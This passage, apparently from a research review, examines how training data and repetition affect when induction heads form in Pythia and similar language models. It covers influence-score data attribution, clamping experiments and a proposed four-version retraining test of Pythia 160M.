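The method estimates how much giving a sample $z$ slightly more weight in training would change a head's performance:

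$$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} f^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} L(z).$$

$\theta_h$ is the head's weights, $f$ is how strongly the head raises the correct token on repeated random text, and $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample $z$. $H$ is a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The researchers approximate it because the exact matrix is too large to invert. A positive score means that training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

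The derivation assumes that the model is at a minimum of its loss, which isn't true early in training. The ranking therefore needs testing, especially since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that such estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of real changes to the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tests the ranking on models from 14M to 160M parameters. The researchers scored every sample in a window of early training, selected roughly the top tenth, and either blocked the gradients from those samples or inserted extra copies of them.

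Blocking the selected samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies of those samples made the heads strengthen sooner. Blocking or adding random samples had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all the runs, so the selected samples affected how fast the heads developed but were not necessary for them to develop.

Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, program code and strings of meaningless characters. To check whether repetition alone explained the effect, the researchers built a comparison set with matching counts of repeated token pairs and triples, and similar subject areas and variety. The top samples still had a stronger effect, so something beyond these counts seems to matter.

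They then had a language model write programs that generated new text with the same structures, and they inserted this text into training. The table shows the induction score at the end of each studied window.

| Model | Synthetic samples | Inserted at step | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 900 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 800 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
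| 70M | 20,000 | 700 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 600 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

These gains don't show that repetition makes the heads start forming earlier in every model. The 14M model's score rose mainly between steps 1,200 and 2,000, well after the insertion. The 160M model's heads had probably begun to form before step 600, given the earlier estimates of roughly 400 steps, so the extra text may only have strengthened existing heads.

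In the experiment's 160M model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 after an intervention, while other heads grew stronger. Measuring only that head could have led to the wrong conclusion about the circuit.

When the researchers slowed the development of induction heads, the model also used earlier text less to predict later tokens, and speeding it up had the opposite effect. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But the intervention changed the training samples, which could have affected in-context learning without acting through the heads. The result shows that these samples influence both the heads and in-context learning. The researchers acknowledge that hidden common causes remain possible.

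They also traced induction heads in OLMo 2 1B and 7B, which took 80 and 384 A100 hours respectively. The highest-ranked samples included word lists, repeated templates and tables, but they did not retrain the models to confirm that these samples mattered. Even a confirmed ranking would cover only past influence, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

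### The deduplicated models as a ready-made experiment

The standard and deduplicated Pythia suites are more useful for studying memorisation than for studying induction heads. EleutherAI trained both with the same architecture and settings, so researchers can compare them to study the effects of repetition without training new models. But deduplication removes near-copies of whole documents, which rarely fall in the same 2,048-token window, and an induction head can use only repetition within that window.

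Removing duplicates also changes the mix of sources, because the Pile deliberately includes several copies of some of them. A difference between the standard and deduplicated Pythia suites could therefore come from fewer repeats or from a different balance of subjects. Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on language-modelling tests, and suggested that the Pile's deliberate copies may behave differently from accidental ones.

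The comparison changes again near step 98,700, when the deduplicated models begin their second pass. For an effect of that pass, the best comparison uses the change in both suites:

$$\Delta = \big(m^{\text{dedup}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{dedup}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(m^{\text{std}}_{\text{after}} - m^{\text{std}}_{\text{before}}\big),$$

where $m$ is the measure of interest. Checkpoints at steps 98,000 and 100,000 would bracket the boundary closely. Subtracting the standard model's change removes changes common to both, such as those from the falling learning rate.

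Pythia has only one deduplicated run at each size, so a difference between the standard and deduplicated suites must also be larger than the normal variation between seeds before it can be attributed to deduplication. PolyPythias provides extra seeds for measuring that variation in the smaller standard models. The 2.8B pair is unsuitable for this comparison because it is probably mislabelled.

### Holding part of a model fixed while the rest trains

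Changing the training text affects every part of a model at once. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the text the same and fixed chosen activations throughout training, a method it calls clamping. This experiment, mentioned at the outset, split the abrupt formation of induction heads into smoother parts.

The experiment used two-layer attention-only models trained on a small artificial task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one character for the model to label. Because the labels changed between sequences, the model had to find the matching character and copy its label.

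A simple example explains why an abrupt change can come from gradual parts. Suppose that a model has to learn three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, but its loss depends only on their products:

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^* b_j^* c_k^* - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2,$$

where stars mark the correct values. While all three are near zero, improving one barely changes the products, so learning is slow. As they grow, each speeds up the others and the loss drops suddenly. If $b$ and $c$ are already correct, $a$ improves smoothly from the start.

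Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model. Giving it a perfect previous-token attention pattern from the start left the abrupt change largely the same. Supplying the first layer's complete output shortened the change from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When they supplied everything needed to find the matching character, the model only had to learn to copy the label, and the loss fell smoothly. They concluded that three parts interact: passing on information about the previous token, matching, and copying.

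Clamping also showed that adding more kinds of character to the training data delayed matching but not copying, while adding more labels delayed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the induction heads, so the full model's loss curve alone couldn't have shown which part each change affected.

Singh and colleagues also trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly. Yet in the full model after training, removing any single head lowered accuracy by at most about 1%. Ablating one head at a time can therefore miss heads that do the same job.

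These results come from models far smaller than most of the Pythia suite, trained on an artificial task with 78,400 distinct sequences. A clamped part also works perfectly from the start, which never happens in ordinary training. The experiment shows which parts can produce an abrupt change, but not that the same three parts determine when such a change happens in Pythia.

### A test of whether repeated text brings induction heads forward

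None of these experiments establishes whether more repetition makes induction heads start forming earlier in a Pythia model, rather than grow faster once they have started. Aoyama and colleagues found only faster growth in small models, but they had too few runs to rule out an earlier start. The following design would test for an earlier start in Pythia 160M.

Start each run from the released step 0 weights, so that no optimiser state is needed, and train for 1,000 steps. Train four versions that differ only in the second half of each 2,048-token window:

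| Version | Change to the second half of the window | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | Checks the replay and gives the normal timing |
| Repeated | Eight 64-token passages copied from the window's own first half | Adds repetition the model can use |
| Swapped | The same passages, exchanged between windows in the batch | Keeps the copies but puts them out of the model's reach |
| Scrambled | The window's own passages, with their tokens in random order | Repeats tokens without preserving which token follows which |

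Overwriting text instead of inserting more keeps the number of updates and the learning rate at each step the same. The main comparison should be between the repeated and swapped versions. Their batches contain exactly the same tokens, so a difference between them can't come from vocabulary or the mix of sources. Scrambled text is also unnatural in other ways, so that version gives only supporting evidence.

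The amount of copied text has to be large because the Pile is already repetitive. Based on the frequency and reliability reported earlier, about 40% of its tokens begin a pair that already occurred in the same window. Copying a quarter of the window would raise this to roughly 55%.

Context length must stay fixed too. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the time an induction head takes to emerge in a minimal model grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues found that in ordinary small models, induction heads usually emerged after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Shortening the context windows to control repetition could therefore make induction heads emerge earlier or later.

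A test could train all four versions from each of ten starting points: the original 160M run and its nine PolyPythias seeds. If the onset varies between seeds by 16%, the upper end of the range in Aoyama and colleagues' small models, ten runs per version should be enough to detect a 20% shift about four times in five. Comparing versions from the same starting point may detect it more often.

Before looking at the altered runs, a researcher can compare the unaltered ones with the released checkpoints up to step 512. The next step is to save each run every 25 steps from step 200, twice as often as Dahiya and Blondin did in their retraining, and score every head on repeated random tokens. The rules for dating should be set in advance, and the results should include both the step where the score begins to rise and the step where it crosses a high threshold. Ablating the strongest heads as a group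 at the end can confirm that copying depends on them.

If the curve bends earlier in the repeated version than in the swapped one, usable repetition makes growth start earlier. If the curve only crosses the threshold earlier, repetition speeds growth without changing when it starts. If the scrambled version matches the repeated one, repeated tokens may be enough even when the tokens that follow them change.

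By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, each run would take about six hours on one A100, or 220 to 240 hours for all 40. A smaller follow-up could test whether natural repetition is necessary by leaving the text unchanged but excluding from the loss every token that completes a repeated pair. A control would exclude the same number of equally common tokens elsewhere. Another follow-up could use Singh and colleagues' method to supply a working previous-token head from step 0. If repetition then no longer changed the onset, its effect probably came through that head.
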